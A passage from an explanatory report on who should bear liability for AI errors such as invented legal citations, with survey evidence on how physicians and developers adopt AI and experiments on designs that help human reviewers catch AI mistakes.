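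Htin would therefore place the main duties on companies. A deployer would have to design the review around what people can do, and train reviewers on how the system fails as well as how it works. After an unexplained harm, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised safety standard. Developers and deployers would both have to monitor the system and report failures, which would help establish P, a number that few firms know. Htin prefers this to making developers pay regardless of fault, which he thinks would discourage innovation and could stifle open-source development. A weakness of the proposal is that a developer could complete every step of a risk-management standard and still sell a tool that invents cases.

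Htin draws partly on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who held that liability should rest with whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose a provider spends $1 million on a feature that looks up every citation, and customers use it on a million memos. Protecting against invented cases then costs $1 per memo, far less than a lawyer's time. But the feature won't detect that a real case fails to support the argument, and it can't extend the manager's deadline. The provider can prevent invented cases most cheaply, a competent lawyer can catch misused ones most cheaply, and only the firm can fix an impossible workload. A single rule for all AI errors would therefore often make the wrong party liable.

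### What the reviewer is there to do

The firm's responsibility also depends on what it appointed the reviewer to do. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish nine roles a person might fill, including correcting errors, taking over when a system breaks down, giving reasons to the people affected, slowing a process down, and simply keeping a human in a job. One person often fills several at once.

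Each role requires different powers. A person who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains decisions must understand how the machine reached them, but may not need the power to change them. A person whose job is to absorb liability needs no power at all. Few firms would be willing to put that role in writing, which is a good reason to require them to document what the reviewer is there to do.

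Crootof and colleagues accept that a person in the loop might legitimately be responsible if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without meaningful authority, the person may only be a "liability sponge", Elish and Tim Hwang's term for someone who absorbs the legal and moral consequences. The lawyer with six memos due by noon may have the power and judgment to stop a bad memo but too little time, and the property specialist approving tax advice may lack the judgment even with enough time.

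They also warn against adding a person to a process just because the algorithm has known weaknesses. A person and a machine together have problems that neither has alone, so they want lawmakers to regulate the whole system, as they already do with railways and nuclear reactors. Michigan, for example, used software called MIDAS to identify fraudulent unemployment claims. An audit later found that 93% of its fully automated fraud findings were wrong, as were 44% of those involving a human reviewer. The reviewers may well have helped, but a process that wrongly accuses people of fraud that often needs more than a reviewer.

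A written description of the reviewer's role could also help settle who pays. If the firm told the lawyer only to confirm that each case exists, then the firm should bear the loss from an error about what a real case decided. If it told the lawyer to check everything and allowed enough time, the lawyer is more responsible.

### Approving the only option

Many approval screens give the reviewer very little to decide. An experiment in *Don't blame me* tested how this affects people's sense of responsibility. The 274 participants watched ten short videos from an autonomous delivery drone. Each time the drone got into trouble, they had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen listed six actions, and a simulated AI greyed out any it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from six, four, two or one. In the first nine videos, the correct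 action was always available. In the last, every action led to a crash.

People with one selectable action decided faster and more accurately than everyone else. Having two options instead of six did not clearly improve accuracy. The one-option group also felt that they had known less about a crash and contributed less to causing it. They felt less responsible for it than the other groups did, but they did not hold the developer more responsible.

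The gain in accuracy is not surprising, because the AI had already removed every wrong action. A real system would sometimes leave people with only a wrong one. People in the one-option group rejected that option in 22 of about 700 decisions, but it was nearly always right, so they had little reason to reject it more often.

In an approve-only workflow where rejecting a draft has no effect, the results depend almost entirely on the AI, and the reviewer whose name is on the record may not feel responsible for them. A firm that relies on reviewers' sense of responsibility to make them check may be removing it with its own software.

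But feeling responsible is not the same as being responsible. No action could have saved the drone on the last flight, yet people who had several options felt more responsible than people who had one. Some of that feeling may have come from earlier crashes that they could have prevented. Still, the result suggests that a firm could make reviewers feel responsible by offering them useless choices, and the researchers warn designers against this. Conversely, a lawyer who approves memos by habit may feel no responsibility for the false citation but may still be at fault if there was time to look it up.

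The participants were mostly not experts, and any crashes were simulated. They also rated only themselves, the AI and its developer. In an office, they might have blamed the employer that gave them a single button.

### When making the user pay leads to checking

An economic model gives the strongest argument for making the person or firm that uses the AI pay, and also shows where that argument fails. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares rules that make either the developer or the operator pay for harm to a third party. The operator is an expert, such as a lawyer or doctor, who decides whether to buy the AI, whether to check its advice and whether to follow it.

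In the model, the expert chooses between a safe course and a risky one, such as settling a case or taking it to trial. The risky course benefits the expert, but if it goes badly, it harms the client by more than the expert gains. The AI recommends one of the two, and its recommendation is correct when it is reliable but no better than a coin toss when it hallucinates. The expert can pay for a check that exposes some hallucinations but not all. A bad outcome also hurts the expert's reputation, so the expert has some reason to be careful even if the developer compensates the client. The developer can spend money to make the AI more accurate, but the expert can't see how much it has spent.

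If the expert is liable, they bear the full cost of a bad decision, so they check whenever checking is worth it. But the developer has no reason to improve the AI, because customers can't see the improvement and won't pay extra for it. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the expert may check too little and follow risky advice because someone else will pay for the harm. Concern for reputation can also make an expert too cautious. An expert who expects to skip the check may avoid a useful AI altogether for fear of a bad outcome.

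Making the operator liable can therefore be the better rule only if it gets the operator to check. If the operator would not check even when liable, the rule removes the developer's reason to invest and brings no benefit. De Chiara and colleagues also find that making the developer liable is better once the AI is accurate enough.

They illustrate this with invented values. The risky course is worth 4 to the expert, but in 30% of cases it causes the client a loss of 20 and the expert a reputational loss of 4. A check costs 0.2 and exposes 80% of hallucinations. A liable expert would not use an AI that was reliable less than about 14% of the time, would use and check one that was reliable between 14% and 89% of the time, and would follow a more reliable one unchecked. Developer liability gives the better overall result once reliability reaches about 65%, when a liable expert would still be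 checking. The percentages don't describe any real tool, but they show that the best liability rule can change while human review is still useful.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule under which the operator pays unless they checked the AI's work, in which case the developer pays. This keeps more of the developer's incentive to prevent errors and leaves only a narrow case for ordinary operator liability. However, it can lead operators to make pointless checks to escape liability. A court would also need proof that the check took place, and a recorded click on "approve" would be poor proof. A developer that expects better reviewers to catch its errors may also spend less on preventing them.

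The result depends heavily on the assumption that customers can't see how accurate the AI is. If they could, the developer could charge more for a better product, and operator liability would give the best outcome. Trustworthy public tests of how often each tool invents cases would strengthen the argument for holding the user liable. The model also assumes that developers improve accuracy only to avoid liability. Real developers also improve it to win customers and protect their reputations, so the model probably overstates how much would be lost by exempting them from liability.

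The larger difficulty in applying the model to workplaces is that its operator is one person. That fits a lawyer working alone, who chooses the tool, decides how long to check and bears the loss. In a firm, the partners choose the tool, the manager sets the deadline and an employee does the checking. The argument for operator liability then supports charging the firm, which can respond by allowing more time. Charging the employee may not lead to any more checking, because the employee can't extend the deadline.

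### Charging the people outside the loop

Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, would move liability to the people who choose an AI system's data, design it and test it. Tschider argues that the person in the loop often serves as a liability shield. A company's manual or contract makes the user responsible for supervising the system, and the company then blames the user when someone gets hurt. Tschider's main example is Tesla, which had defeated most lawsuits over its driver-assistance software when the article appeared. The Miami jury later found the company partly at fault.

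Tschider gives three reasons courts should refuse to enforce contracts that shift liability onto an individual in this way. People cannot effectively supervise a system they don't understand, especially when automation bias inclines them to defer to it. Developers often add a person as a fail-safe without designing the system for one. And a company that can pass its liability to users has less reason to test and fix its product.

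Tschider also proposes a statute that would forbid developers to count on a human when they assess a product's risks, unless they could show that they had thoroughly designed the product for human use. A company that licenses an AI system, as the law firm did, would have to assess the system first and would then be responsible for the risks it accepted, or for all of the risks if it made no assessment. Individual users would not be accountable for negligence but could still be accountable for reckless or intentional conduct.

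Under such a law, the provider of the memo tool would have to consider how much harm the tool would do if nobody read the memos, which is sensible given how often people miss errors. If the harm would be too great, the provider could fix the citations itself or make false ones easy to spot, but telling lawyers to be careful would not be enough.

The argument about understanding is weaker for legal memos than for cars or medical devices, because a lawyer doesn't need to know how a neural network works to look up a case. Excusing all user negligence would also protect a lawyer who had the database open and never searched it, unless professional rules such as Rule 11 still applied. And if De Chiara and colleagues are right, it would remove a useful reason to check while the AI is still only moderately accurate. Another difficulty, which Tschider acknowledges, is that developers may not know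 how customers will use their models. A provider of a general-purpose chatbot can hardly test it for every kind of memo.

### Shared and insured losses

Since all these parties can prevent some errors, it seems natural to divide the loss among them. De Chiara and colleagues find that this brings some of the benefits of charging each party but weakens each one's incentive. Like the lawyer who bore only a quarter of the loss, a firm that pays only part of it has less reason to check. If the firm's share were larger, it would check more, but the provider would invest less. The best split therefore varies by tool, depending on whether the firm's checking or the provider's investment matters more.

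Insurance could make the client more certain to be paid and also encourage firms to take care. Htin argues that insurers in effect apply the Hand formula when they set premiums. If an insurer cuts a firm's premium by $10,000 a year for checking every citation, and the checks cost $6,000, the firm will make them. Insurers also see claims from many firms and may notice a pattern that any one firm would miss or hide. None of this works if the policy excludes AI, as some new policies do, or if every firm pays the same premium however carefully it checks.

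A no-fault fund would pay the client without proof that anyone had been careless. That would help if the provider had deleted its records, or if nobody was at fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that such schemes can draw attention away from blame, explanation and prevention, and that a rich company may find it easier to pay than to change. Making companies with more errors on record contribute more would meet part of this objection, but someone would then have to decide who was responsible for each error.

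Responsibility without fault can be moral rather than financial. Nyholm, Lang and a colleague, writing about healthcare AI whose workings nobody can see, propose that the people involved voluntarily take on some moral responsibility for harms that are not strictly their fault. A hospital might explain a missed diagnosis to the family and change its procedures even though nobody there had been careless. This could close some gaps in accountability, but hospitals may be reluctant if they fear that a court will treat these steps as an admission of fault.

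For ordinary office work, the best rule is probably for the firm to pay the client first. The firm is usually better able to pay than an employee, and it controls the time, training and access that a reviewer needs to check the work. It could then recover part of the money from the provider if a cheap fix to the tool would have prevented the error. The reviewer would answer for carelessness, mainly to the firm or a professional regulator, and only for checks that they had the means to make. This rule is weakest when the contract caps the firm's claim against the provider at a year's subscription, because the firm will then recover only a few hundred dollars of the $50,000 and the provider will have little reason to build the fix.

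## Does unclear responsibility hold back adoption?

A law firm that cannot predict how a court would divide a $50,000 loss might decide not to buy the memo tool. In *AI Is Taking Action. No One Is Accountable*, Hron (2026) argues that AI systems now carry out work for which people remain answerable, and calls this mismatch "one of the biggest barriers to enterprise AI deployment". Hron is chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters, which sells research software and AI tools to lawyers and accountants. The article gives no figures, and it recommends remedies that a company like Thomson Reuters can sell, such as audit trails and source tracking.

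The claim could mean any of these:

- People do not start using AI, because they don't know who would answer for its mistakes.
- People use AI, but only for tasks where a mistake would do little harm.
- Organisations use AI for important work too, but do not let it act until a person approves.

A law firm that drafted every memo with AI and still required a lawyer's sign-off would be evidence against the first two and might be evidence for the last.

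Unclear responsibility is different from unwelcome responsibility. A law that made doctors pay for every AI error would be clear, but it would probably make them less willing to use AI.

### What doctors asked for and what they did

The best test comes from the American Medical Association (AMA), which surveyed American physicians about AI in 2023, 2024 and 2026. In the first survey, 87% said that not being held liable for an AI model's errors was important to their adopting AI. Only data privacy scored as high. Pearson concluded in *AMA takes physicians' collective temperature on current, planned use of AI* that doctors would need this assurance for AI to achieve "sweeping adoption" in American medicine. At the time, 38% of the surveyed physicians used AI.

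Physicians never got assurance about liability, but their use of AI grew anyway. In October 2025, Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* still described AI as entering exam rooms faster than malpractice law could keep up. The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which ran in January and February with 1,692 participants, found that 81% used AI professionally.

That figure is somewhat too high, because it covers "any awareness or use" and so includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The share who named at least one use of AI in their own practice was 72%, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023, so it nearly doubled in about two and a half years. The comparison is imperfect, because in 2026 the AMA added two uses to its list and began counting partly completed questionnaires.

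The AMA's *Physician sentiments around the use of AI in health care* (2025) reports that 82% of doctors in the 2024 survey still said that not being held liable was important. Many of them must have started using AI without that protection, so most did not treat it as a strict condition. Unclear liability could still have slowed them down, but nobody knows how many would have used AI by 2026 if the law had been settled.

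In 2026 the AMA also asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear liability frameworks came first, with an average rank of 3.0, followed by monitoring of products after release at 3.4 and more oversight of AI medical devices at 3.6. Random rankings would have averaged 4 for each item, so liability has a real but modest lead, and 69% of physicians ranked something else first. In 2024 almost half had ranked device oversight first, but liability was not on the list that year, so the change doesn't show that physicians have become more worried about liability.

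The AMA has its own interest in the subject because it campaigns to reduce the burden of what it calls "the broken medical liability system", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Medical professional liability premiums rise for 7th straight year*. This is a reason to be cautious about which questions the AMA asks, though its figures on AI use do little to help its case.

### Which medical tasks grew

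If doctors kept AI to safer work, paperwork should have grown faster than diagnosis. The AMA's surveys give the share of physicians who had incorporated each task into their practice:

| Task | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 6% | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 14% | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 13% | 21% | 28% |
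| Summaries of patients' charts | 8% | 12% | 28% |
| Translation | 11% | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 11% | 12% | 17% |

Use of AI for diagnosis did grow the least, which fits the claim. But use grew fastest for summaries of research and standards of care, which are not obviously low-stakes. A doctor who relies on a summary that gets the recommended treatment wrong could harm a patient as badly as one who accepts a wrong diagnosis.

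Doctors may also have less use for AI in diagnosis than in paperwork. In 2024, 80% considered AI relevant to their practice for billing codes, charts and visit notes, while 54% considered it relevant for diagnosis. Fear of liability might make a doctor less enthusiastic about a diagnostic tool, but it is less likely to make the tool seem irrelevant.

Adoption of AI tools for paperwork also lags behind interest. In 2026 the AMA found that 57% to 58% of physicians were enthusiastic about documentation tools, but only about half that share used them. If fear of being sued over a serious error were the main obstacle, the gap should be small for paperwork.

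### Consequential work in Claude conversations

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. According to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), most research in this area examines intentions, willingness or self-reported use, and little of it observes people relying on AI for decisions that matter.

The Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab at Stanford University found that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of the Claude conversations it studied from April and May 2026. It counted a task as consequential if it affected other people or was hard to undo. Such delegation was most common when people wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep consequential tasks for themselves and give AI tasks for which they are not very accountable. The lab was one of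 three outside research groups that Anthropic (2026) invited to analyse samples of roughly 250,000 conversations without seeing the text.

That is strong evidence against the idea that people generally reserve AI for trivial work, but weaker evidence about professionals who could be sued. A tenant who asks Claude whether to leave a lease has delegated something important, but has no client and signs nothing on anyone's behalf. The sample also leaves out people who were too worried to use Claude, and tasks that Claude's users chose to do themselves.

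Claude sorted the conversations by answering the researchers' questions about each one, and Anthropic warns that a poorly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories. Such mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the original conversations. "Over half" might therefore be quite inaccurate, though it would have to be very wrong for consequential delegation to be rare.

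### Programmers, lawyers and accountants

Programmers have adopted AI faster than doctors. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of respondents used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents chose to take part and that Stack Overflow changed the question in 2025, but neither is likely to explain such a large rise.

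Developers' use of AI tools grew even as their trust in them fell. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports that between 2024 and 2025, the share of developers who used AI tools or planned to rose from 76% to 84%, while the share who trusted the accuracy of AI output dropped from 43% to 33%. People who lose trust in a tool after seeing its errors often keep using it for some tasks, so a survey that finds low trust is a poor guide to how many people have stopped using the tool.

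In 2026 Stack Overflow replaced the question about trust with one that offered conditions. The answers of 14,304 people appear in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026):

- 48% trusted AI output when they could easily verify it.
- 16% trusted it for many tasks but not for important work decisions.
- 16% trusted it for low-risk tasks only.
- 12% did not trust it for most work tasks.
- 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions.

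Stack Overflow combines the answers that express some trust to get 87%, which it calls a huge increase on the year before. That comparison is unreliable because the two years' questions had different answer options. In the more useful breakdown, about a third of developers limited their trust according to what was at stake, which supports the claim about low-stakes tasks, but more cared about whether they could check the result. None of the answer options mentioned who would be responsible for an error, so the survey cannot show how much that mattered.

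Developers' choice of tasks fits either explanation. Among those who develop with AI, 67% use it to write code in areas they know well and 61% to find bugs, but only 20% to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). An error in a live system can reach customers immediately. Changes are also harder to test safely there, and many developers may not run live systems at all.

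Responsibility is clear in law, where lawyers answer for the court filings they sign. If that clarity were what professionals needed before using AI, lawyers should be comfortable using it for filings, and the sanctions for citing invented cases suggest that some are too comfortable. But we can't tell from the sanctions how many careful lawyers the same rule has put off.

*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) draws on interviews with people from several fields, including law and medicine. One participant with knowledge of the courts said people often see adopting AI as "at your own peril". The same person described judges who hesitate to use it because a wrong decision could become a "political liability" if they later ran for office. No liability rule would remove that worry, because voters can vote against a judge over a lawful decision.

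In business more generally, people disagree about who is to blame. *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026), an article in the trade magazine Accounting Today, reports that different studies point to the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board. This confirms that responsibility is unclear, but it doesn't show that this holds back adoption, because accountants could find responsibility unclear and still use AI every day.

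### Letting AI act without approval

The claim that organisations keep a person in the loop because responsibility is unclear may be the most plausible of the three, but it has the least evidence. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, an interview study, a British family doctor said they would feel comfortable only if the technology company accepted liability for its mistakes. If the doctor remained liable, the AI could flag a case red, amber or green, but, the doctor said, "I don't want you to make the decision".

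Only three of the 20 professionals in that study raised legal worries about departing from an AI's recommendation. Two others thought AI might protect them legally by helping to record the reasons for a decision.

Doctors also have other reasons to keep the final say. In another interview study, *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, participants wanted clear rules on liability, but one wanted those rules to leave the decision to the physician and limit the AI to contributing an opinion. Such rules would make responsibility clearer without giving the AI more autonomy.

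Most Claude users seem to keep a similar role for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of the conversations the SALT Lab studied, the person set the direction while Claude assisted, and people usually adapted its output instead of using it word for word. They may have done this to get a better result, regardless of who was liable.

Organisations can also relax their approval rules without any change in liability. At the software company that He and colleagues followed, people reviewed a smaller share of code changes as the volume of AI-assisted work grew. A shortage of reviewers' time seems to explain this better than any new certainty about who would be liable for a bad change.

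### Accuracy, privacy, cost and integration

Doctors who hesitate to use AI have concerns besides liability. In the AMA's 2026 survey, 88% said it was important that a trusted body validate a tool's safety and effectiveness, and 86% wanted assurances about data privacy. When a physician's own institution provided the tool, 42% were concerned about patients' privacy, compared with 71% for other tools.

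In 2024, 68% of them also said it was important that a tool pay for itself within a reasonable time, compared with the 82% who wanted protection from liability. A hospital's finance director might have ranked the two differently.

Many participants in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* named poor integration with existing workflows as another significant barrier to adoption. In professions where burnout is common, even a little extra effort to use a tool can be too much.

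Hospital figures support this explanation. Between April and September 2024, 31.5% of American hospitals reported using generative AI built into their electronic health records, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. Use was more common in teaching hospitals, hospitals that belonged to a larger system and those using Epic's records software. Malpractice law does not change with the brand of records software, so liability is an unlikely explanation for the Epic difference, and convenience and resources are better ones. Simpler predictive tools were much more widely used. They were in 71% of hospitals in 2024, up from 66% in 2023, according to ASTP (2025), the federal office for health technology policy.

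Individual doctors may have little choice about whether they use AI. In 2024, 29% of physicians told the AMA that they had no influence over technology decisions in their practice, up from 20% the year before. If their hospital adds an AI summary to every patient's chart, they may end up using it whatever they think about liability. If the hospital declines to buy a tool, their willingness to use it doesn't matter, but the hospital's own fear of being sued may have influenced that decision.

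Concerns about accuracy and privacy overlap with concerns about liability. A more accurate tool makes fewer errors that someone must answer for, and a privacy breach can lead to a lawsuit. A doctor who cites accuracy may be worried about the same missed diagnosis as one who cites liability.

### Why a list of barriers can't show the cause

A doctor can say in a survey that protection from liability is important without giving anything up. In 2026 the AMA asked about 21 conditions for adopting AI, and majorities rated 19 of them important. Such answers show what doctors would like, but not what they would give up to get it or whether they would behave differently once they had it.

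*Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness*, a survey at a single Romanian centre, found that health workers who knew more about who answers for AI errors were more willing to adopt AI. Teaching people the rules might therefore increase use, but the correlation could also arise because people who already like AI are more likely to read about the rules.

Little other research addresses this question. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a systematic review, found few data on legal questions, and only 3% of the studies it covered mentioned malpractice. The data it did find conflicted. German physicians tended to expect AI to lower their legal risk, for example through better records, while Dutch specialists in digestive diseases saw legal uncertainty as a major disadvantage.

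In theory, liability could either increase or decrease the use of AI. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models physicians who decide which patients to use an AI for, and a company that decides where to improve its accuracy. In the model, a low level of liability for errors that harm disadvantaged patients leads physicians to use the AI less for them. Above a certain level, the company can find it worthwhile to make the AI more accurate for those patients, and physicians then use it more. A survey taken when liability was low would correctly find that it discourages use, but its readers might wrongly conclude that more liability would discourage use further.

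Fear of being sued can also encourage a doctor to follow an AI, because mock jurors have judged radiologists harshly for overruling a correct one. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an older experiment by Kevin Tobia and colleagues, in which jurors' judgements depended on whether the treatment was standard and whether the doctor had followed the AI's advice. Tobia's team found potential jurors "surprisingly favorable" to the use of medical AI, although many legal scholars had expected liability law to be a serious barrier to it. Doctors who have never read this research may still fear being sued, and that fear could reduce their use of AI even if it is exaggerated.

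### What a natural experiment would look like

A natural experiment needs a change in the law that reaches some places and not others, for reasons unrelated to how much people there want to use AI. Suppose half of the American states passed a law on who pays for AI errors. If the share of doctors using diagnostic AI then rose from 20% to 35% in those states and from 20% to 30% elsewhere, the estimated effect of the law would be:

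(35 − 20) − (30 − 20) = 5 percentage points

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that increased use everywhere, such as better models. It works only if use in the two groups of states would have grown at the same rate without the law, which researchers can partly check by comparing growth in the two groups before the law. Records of actual use would be better evidence than another survey, especially if they included which tasks people gave to the AI and whether anyone approved the result.

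The closest study is about childbirth rather than AI. Healthcare Economist's *How does the legal system impact physician adoption of new medical innovations?* (2026) summarises work by Mushinski and Zahran on vaginal births after an earlier caesarean. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists changed its guidance on these births during their study period, 1990 to 2002. Some states judged a doctor's care by local custom and others by national custom, which tends to change only after strong evidence builds up.

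Mushinski and Zahran compared birth records across these states. Doctors judged by national custom were slower to take up a new practice before it became part of that custom, and more likely to use it afterwards. Limits on malpractice damages may have weakened both effects.

So liability rules can change what doctors do, and the same rule can slow the adoption of a practice at first and speed it up later. If AI follows this pattern, doctors in states with a national standard might hold off on diagnostic AI for now, then adopt it quickly once most of the profession has. But a method of delivering babies changes much less from year to year than an AI system does, and no software company shares the blame if a delivery goes wrong.

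The childbirth study also compares two fairly definite standards, so it cannot show what happens when nobody knows the rule. To test that, researchers would need one state to clearly make doctors pay for an AI's errors and another to clearly make the provider pay. Use should rise in both states if uncertainty is the main obstacle, but only in the second if doctors mainly want to avoid paying.

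## Which designs make an AI's errors easier to find?

A better tool might help the lawyer find a false citation, but a clear rule about who is responsible for it would not. According to Gaube and colleagues, whether a reviewer detects errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the reviewer is and how well the available interventions work. An employer can train reviewers and give them authority, but the software largely determines how visible a mistake is.

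Researchers have tested several ways to make mistakes more visible. Some designs made people faster or more confident without improving their catch rate.

### Explanations

Many systems explain their answers in the hope that a reviewer who sees bad reasoning will reject the answer. In most experiments, people accepted wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one, and sometimes more often, perhaps because they took the explanation as a sign of competence.

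*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) used mazes to test the hypothesis that people skip explanations that take as much effort to check as the task itself. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI picked the correct one 80% of the time. Half of the 340 participants saw only the AI's answer. The rest also saw its proposed path highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, that path went through a wall.

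The highlighted path helped people accept fewer wrong answers in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Checking whether a line crosses a wall takes much less effort than searching a large maze, while a small maze is easy to solve anyway.

The form of the explanation also mattered. People who received the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted line, and about as many as people who had no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the line turned blue wherever the AI's path went through a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. But software that can mark the error has already found it, so it could reject the answer itself.

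People also checked more when they had more to gain. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one. Beck and colleagues offered their emissions checkers a bonus that had no consistent effect, but only the most accurate tenth could win it.

Every wrong answer in the maze experiments came with a path that visibly broke the rules, which made the explanations more useful for finding errors. A language model, however, can support a false statement with reasons that contain no visible flaw.

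Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more generally that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They list 29 tests of AI explanations. The explanation clearly helped people and AI together do better than either did alone in only five tests, the same five in which it made verification possible. But Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations made verification possible, so the perfect match is weaker evidence than it seems.

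Most of the other explanations described how the system reached its answer. A tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend might show that age and past arrests influenced the score most. That may help a developer find faults in the tool, but a judge still can't tell whether this defendant will reoffend. Fok and Weld conclude that it hardly matters for a single decision whether an explanation accurately describes the system's reasoning.

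Later experiments mostly fit this view. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites one in which people could verify and steer an AI's data analysis better when the system broke it into steps and assumptions they could edit. In another, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, but they relied on wrong answers even less when they saw the complete solution.

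In the lease memo, a longer explanation of why the client can leave early would only give the lawyer more legal argument to check. A note that the conclusion depends on clause 14 of the lease would be more useful, because the lawyer can read the clause.

### Citations and quoted passages

A reviewer can check a claim faster when the tool quotes the relevant passage beside it than when the tool only cites the source. Suppose an AI-drafted memo says a tenant may leave if the landlord fails to repair the heating within 30 days, and cites a forty-page judgment. With only the citation, the lawyer checking the memo has to open the judgment and find the relevant paragraph. If the tool displays that paragraph beside the claim and the paragraph says 60 days, the lawyer can see the mistake in seconds.

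Fok and Weld treat this as one of the rare cases where highlighted text makes verification possible, if the question is factual and the source is trustworthy. The software also has to copy the passage from the source. If the model writes out the quotation itself, it can invent the quotation too, as happened to the lawyers in the Kansas patent case.

UNC Law Library describes a labelling system that the legal research service Lexis planned in June 2026 for false authorities mentioned in court rulings. It distinguishes four kinds of error, and links and quotations do not expose them equally well:

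- A fictional citation leads nowhere, so a missing or broken link can expose it.
- A fictional case name may be attached to a real citation for an unrelated case. The link then works but opens the wrong case.
- A fictional quotation may be attributed to a real case. The lawyer can expose it by searching the judgment for the words.
- A fictional holding, meaning a decision the court never made, may be attributed to a real case. The lawyer has to read enough of the judgment to know what the court decided.

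UNC Law Library reports that the legal research services Westlaw and Lexis have both occasionally linked a fake case to the real case with the same citation. A lawyer who checked only that the link worked could have wrongly concluded that the fake case was real.

Even a genuine passage can mislead. A judge may describe the losing side's argument at length before rejecting it, and a memo that quotes this description as the court's view would still match the judgment word for word.

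Legal research tools try to prevent invented sources by first searching a database and giving the model the documents they find. The commonly cited estimate of how often these tools still hallucinate, 17% to 33%, comes from a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, so the products tested are more than a year old. UNC Law Library still cited it in June 2026, and no comparable test of the current versions seems to have replaced it. The rate may well have fallen as the models improved, but firms buying these tools today have no good public estimate of how much.

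Links can also make checking less likely. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people treated the presence of citations as a sign that an answer was accurate, and a review by Ryser and colleagues found similar results. A memo with fourteen links looks well researched even if nobody has opened them. Displaying the cited passage beside the claim reduces this danger, because the lawyer can read it without opening a link.

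### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach makes people think before they can accept the AI's answer. Psychologists call such designs cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to fields such as medicine and aviation, where they include checklists, a pause before a diagnosis and a rule that a doctor must consider an alternative.

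*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these designs with 199 online workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the first forcing design, workers had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it.

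When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, workers who saw its suggestion from the start followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for workers using designs that forced them to think. Those designs raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. Workers without the AI got the same meals right 49% of the time, so the designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

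Across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, the forcing designs brought no clear gain. Workers picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% without. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the designs also made people less likely to follow correct suggestions. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss an error than to reject a right answer, and on how often the AI is wrong. With a tool that is right 98% of the time, people would have many more chances to reject a correct answer than they had in this experiment.

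Workers rated the forcing designs as somewhat more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system often, but chance could explain both differences. Across the whole experiment, workers who liked and trusted their version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses software based on which version its employees prefer could therefore pick the one that lets more errors through.

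This experiment's main result combines all three designs, although it is often cited as evidence for having people answer before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the designs, so a 30-second delay may work as well as an independent answer. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only people who enjoy demanding mental work clearly improved when the AI was wrong.

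Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging how likely psychiatric patients were to become violent. The designs failed most markedly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis did no better than those who saw it first, although that trial contained no planted errors.

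Answering first also suits some kinds of work better than others. A radiologist can read a scan before the AI's result appears, and mock jurors were more forgiving of one who did. A lawyer who had to write the memo before seeing the AI's version would save no time. The lawyer could instead write down, before opening the draft, whether the client can probably leave the lease and which clause matters most. That takes a few minutes and might expose a wrong conclusion, but not the false citation, because the lawyer has no prior opinion about whether the cited case exists.

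### Stated confidence and declining to answer

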